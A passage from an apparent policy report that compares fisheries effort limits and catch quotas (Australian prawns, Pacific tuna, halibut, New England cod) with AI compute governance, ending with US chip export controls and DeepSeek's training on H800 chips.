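| 50 years | 1.9% | 2.5 |
| 100 years | 1.3% | 3.7 |

Palomares and Pauly argue that short studies find faster growth in catching power because researchers tend to publish them when an effective new technology has just arrived. A study of the five years when a fleet adopts satellite navigation finds rapid growth, while a study of a whole century also includes long periods when little changed. If they are right, the short studies are accurate for the periods they cover but misleading as a guide to later decades.

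Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *The risk of underestimating long-term fisheries creep*, objected that the long studies are biased too, because they often miss new equipment on existing boats and the knowledge that crews build up. Hoyle's own estimates for Japanese tuna boats in the western Pacific have this weakness, since they measure only the gain from newer boats replacing older ones. Between 1976 and 2010, that gain was about 0.7 per cent a year for bigeye tuna and 1.7 per cent for yellowfin across the main region. Both explanations could be right, in which case short studies overstate long-run growth and long ones understate it.

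The choice of rate matters greatly over long periods. Growth of 3.2 per cent a year for a century would multiply catchability by 23, whereas the equation gives 3.7. Hoyle also describes another group's model, in which growth of 5 per cent a year best explained the pattern of world catches in the twentieth century, although part of that growth came from more efficient fishing methods replacing less efficient ones. Hoyle advises testing a range of rates and remembering that zero is rarely plausible. None of these averages shows how much of the growth was a response to regulation.

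### Cutting days every year

To offset technological creep, a regulator has to keep cutting allowed effort. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, use this rule in a model of the world's fisheries:

allowed effort = target fishing mortality ÷ current catchability

If catchability grows by 3.2 per cent a year, a boat that starts with 200 days should have 146 after ten years. At 1.3 per cent it should have 176, and at 5 per cent, 123. The regulator therefore has to defend a cut every year while unsure how large it should be. Some prawn and tuna managers have adjusted their units of effort for this reason.

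Creep can also hide the need for a cut, because managers often judge the size of a stock by how much boats catch per day. If catchability doubles while the number of fish halves, the catch per day stays the same. In Scherrer and Galbraith's simulations, technological progress under weak regulation raised profits and kept catches steady for a while as fish stocks declined.

The EU's 2009 plan could have offset creep, since it required further cuts until fishing mortality reached the target. But the cuts also affected fishing for other species. In 2005 and 2006, North Sea cod were at a record low while haddock, which boats often catch with cod, were at their highest level in 30 years. A boat that ran out of days could leave part of its haddock quota uncaught. A uniform cut also takes the same share of days from an owner who has bought no new equipment as from one with the latest sonar. The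 advisory councils through which the industry responded complained that the percentages seemed arbitrary and that the EU had not considered the economic effects.

The National Federation of Fishermen's Organisations, an English industry body, called effort control "a colossal distraction" and argued that it was difficult to show that limits on time at sea had directly saved a single cod (NFFO 2012). It relied on STECF's conclusion that fishing mortality does not fall linearly with effort. This supports the weaker claim that a regulator may have to cut days by more than the desired cut in mortality, but it doesn't show that cutting days is useless.

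The industry did like being able to earn back fishing effort. NFFO's *Cod Plan* credits this provision with moving boats away from cod-rich areas and reducing discards. Kraak and colleagues agreed that it had encouraged better nets and temporary closures but found that in most cases nobody could demonstrate the required reduction in cod mortality. In the Scottish scheme, the closures reduced North Sea cod catches in 2010 by only about half as much as expected.

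The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/2094* (2016) ended the effort regime on 1 January 2017. The EU was introducing an obligation to land all the cod that boats caught, and lawmakers concluded that effort limits made it harder for crews to adapt by changing their gear or fishing grounds. The official reasons did not include technological creep. Lawmakers kept a simpler input control, a ceiling on the total engine power of the boats allowed to fish in each area, to prevent shifts in fishing that might set back the cod's recovery.

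## Stronger cases for effort limits: Australian prawns, Pacific tuna and Tasmanian lobster

The European Union gave up limiting cod fishing days in 2017, but Australia has limited inputs in its Northern Prawn Fishery since 1977. Trawlers there tow nets for banana and tiger prawns along the tropical north coast. The fishery's regulators at first made much the same mistakes as those of British Columbia's salmon fishery, then spent decades changing the unit they limited and reducing how much of it the fleet could use.

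### Units of hull and engine

In 1974, after exceptional monsoon rains, boats caught more than 12,500 tonnes of banana prawns, about three times the long-run sustainable yield. More boats arrived, and in 1977 the government stopped admitting new ones. Jarrett's *Changes in Fleet Capacity and Ownership of Harvesting Rights* reports that the entry criteria were so generous that 292 boats got licences, although only 145 had fished the year before. Owners could transfer a small trawler's licence to a larger one, and a shipbuilding subsidy covered about a fifth of construction costs. Shipyards built 117 trawlers under the subsidy between 1977 and 1982.

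In 1984 regulators gave each boat a B unit, which was the right to fish, and a number of A units for its capacity:

A units = units for hull volume below deck + units for engine power

An owner who wanted a bigger boat or a stronger engine had to buy A units from someone else, so the fleet's total number of units could not grow. The units covered engines, which British Columbia had not restricted. Jarrett, in *Initial Allocation of Unitisation (Boat/Engine Units) as Harvesting Rights*, judged that the units worked fairly well at first, but boatbuilders and engine makers learned to design around them. Builders changed the layout below deck so that a larger boat measured the same. Manufacturers gave engines a lower official rating, and owners got the extra power back by running them faster. A mechanic could also change the injectors and fuel settings after installation, and nobody measured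 the engine again. By the late 1990s, a new trawler had more fishing power than most older ones but considerably fewer units.

Meanwhile, regulators were removing units through a buyback, which they opened in 1985 and funded with a government grant and an industry levy. When brown tiger prawns declined seriously in the western Gulf of Carpentaria, scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommended cutting fishing effort by a quarter. The fishery missed its target of reducing A units from 133,269 to 70,000 by 1990. It then set a target of about 54,000 for 1993, supported by a A$40 million loan that the industry would repay, and agreed that owners would have to surrender units if the buyback fell short.

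The threat of a compulsory cut undermined the buyback. Owners who planned to stay needed spare units to keep fishing after the cut, so in 1992 they bid the market price up to more than A$2,000 a unit, while the buyback paid at most A$950. On 1 April 1993 the government cancelled 30.76 per cent of the remaining active units, and the number of boats fishing fell from 171 to 124.

The boats that stayed did well. According to Jarrett, the average trawler lost A$57,410 in 1989–90 and made A$256,310 in 1997–98, although the fleet's total catch had not grown. High prawn prices, low interest rates and cheap fuel helped, but Jarrett argued that a larger fleet could not have earned as much per boat. The market price of an A unit rose from A$50–100 in 1985 to A$6,500 in 2000. At the later price, all the units were worth about A$350 million, which suggests that buyers expected the profits to last. But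 a newcomer had to pay for those profits in advance. In 1997–98 the average return was 27 per cent on the boat alone and 8 per cent when the value of the licence was included.

The prawn stocks fared worse than the owners, because removing units had not offset the growth in each boat's catching power. By the end of the 1990s, the fleet was overfishing both species of tiger prawn.

### From boats to nets

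In 2000 regulators replaced A units with gear rights, which each allow an owner to tow a certain length of headrope, the rope along the top of a trawl net's mouth. They planned to allocate about 15 per cent less gear than the fleet had towed in 1997. Headrope length is more closely tied to the catch than hull volume is, because a wider net sweeps more seabed in an hour. An inspector can also measure a net more easily than the true power of an engine at sea.

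The new unit also made cuts easier. An owner without enough A units could not fish at all, but an owner whose gear rights shrink can tow a smaller net, lease more rights or combine the rights of two boats. *Effort rights-based management* (Squires, Maunder and colleagues, 2016) states that effort programmes have always issued rights in fixed units rather than as shares of a total. Gear rights are closer to shares, since regulators can change the length of net that every right allows. They have both raised and lowered it, and for the 2008 tiger prawn season they let the fleet use a third more gear.

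Before the 2026 tiger prawn season, the Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) decided to cut the headrope value of each right by 31 per cent. An owner with 30 metres of headrope would be left with 20.7 and need about 45 per cent more rights to tow the same nets. AFMA's aim was mainly economic. All the prawn stocks were above the levels that indicate serious trouble, but the brown tiger prawn stock was below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. AFMA expected some boats to leave the fishery even without a cut, but more slowly.

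A limit on nets still leaves owners free to improve everything else, and regulators also limit fishing time. Chapman and Cao, in *An agent–based bioeconomic model of a fishery with input controls*, estimated how upgrades would weaken a shorter season. They built a hypothetical fishery from the Northern Prawn Fishery's tiger prawn data, with six competing operators who could each invest in their boats. The totals cover five years, and the stock is what remains at the end:

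| Rule | Boat-days | Catch (tonnes) | Remaining stock (tonnes) | Net returns (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37-week season | 86,807 | 19,488 | 2,874 | 46.3 |
| 22-week season | 68,929 | 19,397 | 4,060 | 58.6 |
| 22-week season, no upgrades | 75,264 | 19,003 | 5,069 | 64.4 |

Shortening the season cut fishing days by a fifth and the catch by less than half a per cent. Catch figures alone would miss the benefits. The rule left 41 per cent more prawns in the water and raised returns by more than a quarter, because the fleet spent fewer days chasing a depleted stock. Banning upgrades helped further. Without that ban, the season had to shrink to about 12 weeks to leave as many prawns as a single profit-seeking owner would. Chapman and Cao estimated the gain from the ban at about A$6 million and noted that enforcing it should not cost more than that.

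### A catch that is hard to forecast

The fishery planned to introduce individual quotas in 2012, and World Fishing reported that AFMA would make a final decision that June. But AFMA was still limiting nets and fishing days more than a decade later.

Jarrett suggested that quotas had been unsuitable because managers could not predict the right catch with enough certainty. That remark was about the choice of gear rights around 2000, so it doesn't establish why AFMA held back after 2012, but prawn biology makes the same reason plausible. In Chapman and Cao's model, prawns enter the fishery at six months old and live for about another year. By the time scientists have estimated one season's stock, most of those prawns are dead, and the next catch depends on young prawns that nobody has counted.

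Banana prawns also depend on the rains. AFMA's *NPRAG Minutes May 2025* (2025) record that fewer boats fished that year's banana prawn season than any earlier one, because the monsoon came late. A quota set before the rains could stop boats early in a wet year and would restrain nobody in a dry one. Squires and colleagues also point out that setting an effort limit too high is less dangerous than setting a quota too high, because under an effort limit the catch still falls with the stock.

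Managers still have to forecast how much effort to allow. For the 2024 tiger prawn season, AFMA set a total of 4,013 boat days, well below the 2023 figure. It had no concerns about the sustainability of any of the four stocks; the lower figure came from a model designed to find the most profitable level of fishing. AFMA chose to count the fleet's days against the total, which it considered more precise than fixing the season's dates in advance.

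Business has still been poor. AFMA's *NPRAG November 2024 minutes* (2025) record that industry members expected to make no profit from that year's tiger prawns. They had only just sold the last of the 2023 catch, the Japanese market was down by a quarter, and farmed prawns were competing for buyers. Skippers were leaving the fishery. The 2025 banana prawn season and the tiger prawn season that followed were both poor, according to AFMA's *NPRAG November25 Minutes* (2026). By May 2026 the rains had been strong, but boats were struggling to find fuel. These complaints come from the industry rather than from audited accounts, but they concern prices, weather and fuel, which no limit on nets can control.

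### Tuna days in the Pacific

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of Pacific island countries, manage access to their tuna through the Vessel Day Scheme. The governments hold the fishing days and sell fishing nations the use of them for a limited time. Squires and colleagues report that the receipts are often a major source of government revenue. In Gordon's terms, this revenue is rent that the fleets would otherwise have competed away.

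The scheme sorts seiners' fishing days by vessel size, because otherwise replacing small vessels with large ones would raise the catch without using more days. If a large vessel used up one and a half days of allowance for each day at sea, a fleet with 300 days could send large vessels out for only 200. But Squires and colleagues point out that vessels also vary considerably in how much of a day they spend fishing.

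Another weakness is that the governments sell the days, so they gain by stretching the days and by keeping more vessels in the fishery than it needs, which increases demand. High revenue doesn't prove that the limit protects the tuna. Fleets might pay more for a day because days are scarce, or because sonar lets them catch more on each one. Squires and colleagues contrast the tuna fishery with the squid fishery around the Falkland Islands, where one government holds the rights and a small number of vessels or companies use them. There, everyone gains from raising the fishery's total profit.

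### How much profit a leaky limit can save

*A Bioeconomic Model of the Tasmanian Rock Lobster Fishery* (Carrington and Chandra, 1986) reports that Tasmania has limited entry to the fishery since 1967. In *Estimating the elasticity of substitution between restricted and unrestricted inputs* (1991), the economist Harry Campbell (not the Campbell who described British Columbia's early licensing) measured how easily the fishers could replace restricted inputs with unrestricted ones. He concluded that licence limits could preserve a significant part of the fishery's profit, even with some substitution.

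The invented fishery used earlier to explain Gordon's model shows why. At best it makes a profit of 1, and with free entry it makes nothing. Now suppose that effort requires two equally weighted inputs, that each costs half a unit, and that the regulator fixes one of them at the most profitable level. Fishers then add the other input for as long as it pays them individually:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort | Catch | Profit |
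|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 2.44 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 2.70 | 0.44 |
| No limit on either input | 3 | 3 | 0 |

At an elasticity of 2, effort doubles despite the limit, yet the fishery keeps 44 per cent of the profit it could have made. The substitute is worse value than the input it replaces, so fishers stop adding it well before the profit is gone. A limit can therefore be worth having even when fishers substitute heavily around it, at least until better technology lets the permitted inputs catch more.

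Tasmania later adopted individual quotas anyway. Squires and colleagues write that four Australian rock lobster fisheries, including Tasmania's, switched from tradable traps to quotas because protecting the stock required more and more restrictions, which made fishing inefficient. In their account, the old rules still controlled total effort. They give this reason for the four fisheries as a group, so Tasmania may have had others. These fisheries tended to give each existing trap an equal share of the total allowed catch. With 10,000 traps and a limit of 1,000 tonnes, for example, each trap would carry the right to land 100 kilograms.

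### When effort limits work

An effort limit works best when fishers cannot easily replace the input it restricts, but no restricted input in these fisheries stayed hard to replace for long. Hull and engine units were a fair measure in 1984 and badly out of date 15 years later. The prawn fishery did better than British Columbia because its regulators kept changing the unit and reducing the amount allowed, even when that forced boats out.

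Such cuts need the fishers' consent, or at least their tolerance, which is easier to get from a small group that expects to keep the gains. Industry members of the prawn fishery's advisory council asked for the 1977 freeze, and the industry took on the debt for the later buyback. The tuna scheme is also run by only a few parties, but they earn their money by selling the fishing days they are supposed to limit.

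Squires and colleagues consider catch rights better in a narrow economic sense, because a fisher with a fixed quota profits by cutting costs. They think the choice becomes less clear once regulators count the cost of estimating stocks and checking landings. A quota suits a long-lived species such as lobster better than it suits prawns, because managers can estimate the lobster stock from one year to the next. The Faroe Islands chose to limit fishing days partly because catches in their mixed fishery were hard to forecast. By inference, the difficulty of measuring what an AI model can do strengthens the case for limiting compute, but only if regulators can keep lowering the limit as developers learn to do more with less compute.

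## The move to catch quotas: Pacific halibut and New England cod

When governments moved from limiting boats to limiting catches, they often capped a fishery's total catch and, at the same time, divided it into shares owned by particular fishers. The Pacific halibut fishery shows the effect of each change separately, because its total catch was capped long before anyone owned a share of it.

### Racing for a fixed total

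Regulators set a total allowable catch for British Columbia's halibut and closed the season when the fleet had taken it. In 1979 they also limited the number of licences, but after protests from fishers they issued 435, although only about 300 boats were active. Squires, Jeon and colleagues, in *Controlling excess capacity in common-pool resource industries*, give the figures for the years that followed:

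| Year | Season (days) | Active boats | Catch (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 65 | 333 | 5.7 |
| 1985 | 22 | 363 | 9.6 |
| 1988 | 14 | 435 | 12.9 |
| 1990 | 6 | 435 | 8.6 |
| 1991 (individual quotas begin) | 214 | 433 | 7.2 |
| 1993 (trading begins) | 245 | 351 | 10.6 |
| 1994 | 245 | 313 | 9.9 |

The ceiling on the catch held, but owners took up the unused licences, hired larger crews and fished for more of each day, so the fleet needed ever less time to reach the total. The catch per boat per open day rose from about 260 pounds in 1980 to about 3,300 in 1990. Part of that rise probably came from more plentiful halibut, and few boats would have fished on all 65 open days in 1980. Regulators added limits on boat length and gear, but the season kept shrinking.

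A shorter season also takes a larger fleet. If every boat catches the same amount per day, the smallest fleet that can take the whole total is:

boats needed = total allowable catch ÷ (daily catch per boat × days in the season)

In a hypothetical fishery with a total catch limit of 9 million pounds, where each boat catches 5,000 pounds a day, 30 boats would reach the limit in 60 days and 300 boats would reach it in six. As owners add capacity to catch more before the closure, the next season gets even shorter.

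Alaska's halibut fishery had no limit on entry, and the same race developed there. EDF's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, a summary from an environmental group, reports that in the last years before quotas the fleet landed its whole limit, about 43 million pounds, in a few days. *Instrument choice in a fishery* (Boyce, 2004) notes that openings, whose dates were fixed in advance, could last less than 24 hours and sometimes fell during fierce storms.

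Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski report in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* that the Alaskan fleet sometimes exceeded its annual limit because the season was too short for managers to keep up. Boats crowded onto the same grounds, tangled their lines and lost gear. Processing plants received more fish than they could handle and froze most of it, which lowered the price fishers got.

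### What individual shares changed

A group of British Columbia's halibut fishers asked for individual quotas, and in 1990 a majority voted for them. The regulator gave each boat owner a free share of the total catch, based on the size of the boat and its best catch in the previous four years. The season went from 6 days in 1990 to 214 in 1991, a change so fast that the quotas were probably the cause. Under the old rule, other boats would take any fish a crew left in the water, but a crew with its own quota could catch its share later.

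In 1991 and 1992, owners couldn't sell quota separately from their boats, and the number of active boats barely changed. Trading began in 1993, and by 1996 only 281 boats were fishing. To see why trading matters, suppose halibut sells for $3 a pound, and one owner spends $2 to catch a pound while another spends $1.50. A pound of quota is worth $1 to the first owner and $1.50 to the second. Both gain if the first sells to the second at a price in between, and an owner who sells all his quota can take his boat out of the fishery.

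The longer season also let boats supply the market for fresh fish. Among the boats that Squires and colleagues sampled, the average inflation-adjusted price rose from C$2.03 a pound in 1988 to C$3.08 in 1991 and C$3.85 in 1994. Scarcity must explain some of the first increase, since the fleet landed 44 per cent less halibut in 1991 than in 1988. But the price rose again between 1991 and 1994, even though landings grew by more than a third. The average sampled boat caught 35 per cent less fish in 1994 than in 1988 but earned 23 per cent more.

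To measure excess capacity, Squires and colleagues compared each boat with the most productive boats in the sample and estimated how much it could land in a day with unlimited crew and fuel, given its tonnage and the abundance of halibut. Between 1988 and 1994 this daily capacity fell by 45 per cent for small boats and 36 per cent for large ones. The average boat in the 1994 sample was slightly longer, but crews were smaller and worked shorter days. So the quotas reduced capacity partly by retiring boats and partly by removing the reason to work at the old pace.

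The results for how fully owners used their boats are less clear. The average boat used 47 per cent of its daily capacity in 1988 and 23 per cent in 1991, when the total had fallen and owners could not yet trade quota. It used 55 per cent in 1994, but the change since 1988 is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for either size of boat. The samples were small, with 44 boats in each of the first two years and 19 in the last, and each contained different boats.

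Alaska introduced individual quotas in 1995. NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024) shows that the first season ran from 15 March to 15 November and that later seasons were about as long. Szymkowiak and colleagues report that by 2014 the halibut fishery had 73 per cent fewer boats and 44 per cent fewer quota holders.

It is uncertain how much of that decline the quotas caused. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management* (2016) declined to attribute such trends to the programme, because nobody knows how the fishery would have developed without it. Falling catch limits may also have led holders to pool their quota on fewer boats. It is much safer to attribute the longer season to the quotas, because it followed them immediately on both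 sides of the border.

The evidence on safety is weaker. For the review, researchers held a workshop with 18 people from the fishery, including crew members, boat owners and recent entrants. The participants thought the work had become safer because crews could wait out bad weather and sleep more at sea. A federal safety assessment also concluded that some hazards had probably declined, but found that people were still dying in the fishery.

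### Who ended up with the quota

Alaska's two quota fisheries, halibut and sablefish, probably lost several thousand crew jobs as boats left and the remaining ones needed smaller crews. Workshop participants said the crew members who stayed had less bargaining power and received a smaller percentage of the boat's revenue. But boats were earning more, so a season's pay had generally risen and become more predictable.

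The allocation favoured the first generation of quota holders over the next. The first holders received their shares free and could borrow against them to buy more. Later entrants had to pay them for the right to fish, much as newcomers to Australia's prawn fishery had to buy expensive units. People could still enter the halibut fishery, and by 2015 new entrants held 56 per cent of the quota. But the rate of entry had dropped considerably over 20 years, as quota prices rose and catch limits fell.

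Alaska's regulators wanted working fishers to own the quota, and generally required holders to be on board when somebody fished it. They exempted most of the original recipients, who could hire a skipper instead. Hired skippers landed 13 per cent of the halibut in 1995, 46 per cent in 2010 and 38 per cent in 2014. The quota holder typically kept between 50 and 60 per cent of the revenue. There are also anecdotal reports of later buyers who satisfy the rule by riding along without fishing.

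Other protections worked better. The rules tie each share to a class of boat length and generally prevent any boat from landing more than half a per cent of the total halibut quota. Boats under 35 feet made up 38 per cent of the halibut fleet before the programme and averaged 35 per cent under it. The drawback of these limits on trading is that they keep some boats fishing that would have left the fishery if trading were unrestricted.

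Small communities on the Gulf of Alaska still lost quota in the early years, as local holders sold it or moved away with it. In 2004 the Council let 42 of them buy halibut and sablefish quota through non-profit organisations and lease it to residents. To qualify, a community had to have fewer than 1,500 people, a record of landing these fish, and no road to a larger town.

These are serious objections to giving away tradable shares, but not to capping the catch. Regulators could have auctioned the shares and kept part of the rent for the public. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council recognised that introducing auctions after 20 years would raise questions of fairness, because many of the original recipients had already sold their shares and left with the money.

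### Evidence from other fisheries

The largest study of whether individual quotas protect fish is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), by Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham. (A catch share is any dedicated share of a total catch, held by a person, cooperative or community.) They gathered catch records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003 and identified 121 that had adopted individual quotas or close variants. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10 per cent of its highest catch up to then. By 2003 about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by that definition, and the rate among quota fisheries was about half that among the others.

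Governments might have given quotas to fisheries that were already healthier. To test for this, the researchers matched quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem, or for the same genus or species, and separately compared each fishery with its own past. In the matched comparisons, collapse was about 7 percentage points less common under quotas. Each additional year under quotas lowered the collapse rate by roughly another half point, about enough to offset the rising trend in collapse among fisheries without quotas.

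Two problems limit what this result can prove. First, a catch can be small because managers have cut the limit to let a stock recover. Costello and his co-authors agreed that the size of the stock would be a better measure, but no worldwide database of stocks existed. They argued that their measure probably overstated collapse and so made any benefit from quotas harder to detect. Second, every quota fishery in the study had a scientifically determined total catch limit as well as individual shares, while many of the others may have had no effective total. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of dividing the total from the benefit of having one.

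Timothy Essington's *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries* (2010) reached a more modest conclusion. It compared 15 catch-share programmes with fisheries that had no catch shares, or with their own earlier records. On average, fish populations were no larger under catch shares, but crews discarded a smaller proportion of their catch, and landings and the rate of fishing varied less from year to year. Steadier catches are useful to fishers and managers, but they are a much smaller benefit than the global study suggested.

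The evidence that shares slow the race to fish is stronger. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) paired each of 39 American catch-share fisheries with a similar fishery that had no shares, and compared the two before and after the change. Seasons lengthened under catch shares, both in the pooled data and when the researchers combined separate estimates for each pair. The longer halibut season was therefore an extreme case of a common effect. Together, these studies suggest that individual shares reliably change how people fish, while the number of fish left in the sea depends more on the total allowed catch.

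### New England cod

New England's trawlers catch cod together with haddock, flounder and other bottom-dwelling species, known as groundfish, so a single trip can count against several catch limits. From the mid-1990s, federal regulators relied mainly on limiting days at sea, which they cut repeatedly. They also closed some areas and restricted how much cod a boat could land per trip. In May 2010 they introduced firm annual catch limits and let boats form cooperatives called sectors, each with a share of the limits based on its members' past landings. Boats with nearly all of the fishery's catch history joined. Because regulators introduced the limits and the shares together, the effects of the two are harder to separate here than in the halibut fishery.

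The cod did not recover. A 2008 assessment had shown the Gulf of Maine stock rebuilding, and regulators used it to set the first limits. A new assessment in 2011 found far fewer fish, and regulators cut the Gulf of Maine limit by 77 per cent for 2013. In 2014 federal scientists estimated that the spawning stock was 3 to 4 per cent of its target. The early limits had been too high to protect the cod even if every boat had obeyed them. Andrew Pershing and colleagues argued in 2015 that rapid warming had reduced cod survival and that managers had failed to allow for it, though other scientists disputed their analysis.

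The catch counts were unreliable as well. Sector boats had to land every legal-sized cod they caught, and each used up quota. When cod quota was scarce, leasing enough to cover an extra fish could cost more than the fish would sell for, so a crew could save money by throwing it overboard unseen. Observers sailed on only a minority of trips, and regulators used their records to estimate discards on the rest. Analysts working for the New England Fishery Management Council later found signs that crews behaved differently without an observer aboard, which would bias those estimates.

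In 2017 Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest groundfish fleets in the United States, pleaded guilty to misreporting about 780,000 pounds of fish over four years. Much of it was cod and other scarce species that he recorded as haddock, which had plentiful quota. Regulators normally compare a boat's report with that of the dealer who buys its fish, but Rafael owned the dealer too. False reports also distort later limits, because scientists use recorded catches to estimate how many fish are left.

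In 2023 regulators set a target of having an observer or cameras on every sector trip, if federal money covers the cost. New England's experience doesn't show that limits on days at sea would have protected the cod better. The stock was already depleted when that system ended, and regulators would have used the same mistaken assessment to set the number of days. But under a limit on days, catches would probably have fallen somewhat as the cod became harder to find.

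A mixed fishery can manage scarce species well if its fishers have a reason to avoid them. Abbott, Wilen and Reimer, in *Technology or Incentives?*, studied Bering Sea trawlers that fish for sole and other groundfish but also catch halibut by accident. Before 2008, the boats shared limits on accidental halibut, and regulators typically closed a fishery when its boats reached the limit. From 2008, most of the boats held their share of the limits through a single cooperative of 16 vessels and seven companies. These boats then moved away from areas rich in halibut, changed grounds after a haul with too many, and fished less at night, when halibut were more common.

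Earlier economic models had suggested that trawlers had little control over which species they caught. Abbott and colleagues argue that those results reflected crews' weak incentives to be selective rather than a limit of the technology. Any elasticity of substitution measured under one set of rules, including Dupont's for salmon boats, may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do under another. By inference, estimates of how well AI developers can do without compute may have the same problem if the developers studied had plenty of it.

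### Why weaker rules lasted

The race for halibut went on for years after its costs were obvious. Boyce looked for an explanation in who gained from it. His model contains fishing captains, consumers, the suppliers of boats and other inputs, and a regulator who gives some weight to the welfare of each group. The annual catch is fixed, so:

annual catch = length of the season × fleet's catch per day

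In a short season, the fleet has to catch a lot each day, which takes many boats and a lot of equipment. The suppliers of that equipment sell more, and at higher prices, while the fishery's profit disappears. Individual quotas spread the same catch over a longer season, so captains and consumers gain and suppliers lose. Boyce concluded that a regulator would choose rules that wipe out the fishery's profit only if it cared far more about suppliers than about captains.

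In the model, a severe limit on each boat can even raise total spending on inputs if anyone may enter the fishery, because the same catch then takes many more boats. Boyce's example is Bristol Bay, where regulators once banned engines and winches on salmon boats, so crews had to fish under sail and haul their nets by hand. This suggests that a cap on the compute in each AI training run, with no limit on the number of developers or runs, might not reduce chip sales at all. Chip makers could therefore find such a cap easier to accept than a limit on total compute.

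Boyce's argument is theoretical. He inferred the regulator's priorities from the rules it chose and did not test them against evidence of lobbying. The shipbuilding subsidies in Canada and Australia fit his argument well. But in his model captains as a group gain from quotas, whereas some of Alaska's fishermen strongly opposed them. The fishermen who did best in the race for fish stood to lose their advantage, crews had reason to fear for their jobs, and villages had reason to fear losing access to the fishery. These concerns could have delayed quotas even if boatbuilders had no influence.

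The model helps explain why people in some fisheries with limited entry saw little need for quotas. A licence limit strict enough to lengthen the season already captures much of the available profit, and Boyce found that adding quotas then brings only a small gain. British Columbia's halibut licences did not have this effect because the government issued far more of them than there were active boats.

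### What a catch quota needs

A quota limits output only if someone can count that output. Halibut are large, valuable fish, and a buyer weighs them when a boat comes in, so an official can subtract each landing from the holder's quota. Cod are just as easy to weigh, but the weight at the dock doesn't include fish the crew threw back. A limit on what AI models can do, which seems to be the closest equivalent to a catch quota, would likewise depend on whether tests detect everything a model can do.

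Managers also have to be able to defend the total catch limit to scientists and to the people who lose income when it falls. Halibut live for decades, so managers can learn a good deal about the next year's stock from one year's survey. Australia's prawn managers, who kept limiting nets and fishing days, did not have this advantage. Even with a long-lived fish, managers have to be willing to cut the limit sharply when an assessment turns out to be wrong, as New England's managers did in 2013.

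Monitoring costs money every year, and the people fishing have little reason to volunteer for it. Alaska charges its quota holders a fee that recovers the additional cost of managing the programme, collecting data and enforcing the rules. Charging such a fee is easier in a fishery that quotas have made profitable than in one like New England's, where boats were losing most of their cod quota just as regulators needed more observers.

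## US chip export controls and the Chinese response

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. These export controls are the closest thing so far to a real limit on compute, although they restrict access to chips rather than the size of training runs. Chinese developers may train for as long as they like on chips they already own, chips made in China, or imported chips too weak to be covered by the controls. American developers can buy as many of the best chips as they can afford.

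### Chips built to fit the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote the first rule. It identified an advanced chip by two measurements. The first was processing performance, which takes account of how many operations a chip performs per second and how long the numbers are:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

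The threshold for the first measurement was 4,800. The second measurement was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the threshold for interconnect speed as 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow links should be less useful to them. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds.

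Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, therefore had to change only one of the two. Simpson Thacher (2023), a law firm, describes how Nvidia and other companies made special chips for China with slower links and the same peak performance. Nvidia based its A800 on the A100 and its H800 on the newer H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800's links to neighbouring chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The H800's processing performance was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but its slower links made it legal to sell, much as an Alaskan seiner could be built wider and still meet the 58-foot length limit.

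In October 2023, BIS dropped interconnect speed from the rule. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS believed that the chips designed around the first rule could train models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Since then, a data-centre chip has needed a full licence if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip also has a performance density of 5.92 or more:

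performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Removing the interconnect-speed criterion was enough to capture the A800 and H800, because both chips were already above the performance threshold of 4,800. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, however, reported officials as saying that the density threshold would capture them. The density threshold addresses a different workaround, in which a buyer makes up for weaker chips by buying more of them. BIS could have lowered the performance threshold to 1,600 for every chip, but CSET points out that this would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. Density helps separate old chips from new ones, because newer chips do more work per square millimetre.

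A designer can still get under a density threshold by making a large chip slower. The rule's lower tier, which required an expedited licence for sales to China, began at a total processing performance of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just below the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds, with a performance of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. It used as much silicon as an H100 to deliver about 15 per cent of the performance, so complying this way was much more wasteful than slowing down the links between chips.

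The H20 was still good at running models, because generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, which the 2023 thresholds did not cover. The US government began requiring an export licence for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to grant licences that summer. BIS has at least changed its measurements quickly, replacing the first set after one year, while Australia's prawn managers took 16 years to switch from measuring hulls and engines to measuring nets.

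### What DeepSeek did with slower links

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training it on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 revision. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek made R1, which it released in January 2025, by training V3's base model to reason through problems at length. It later reported that this took another 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price.

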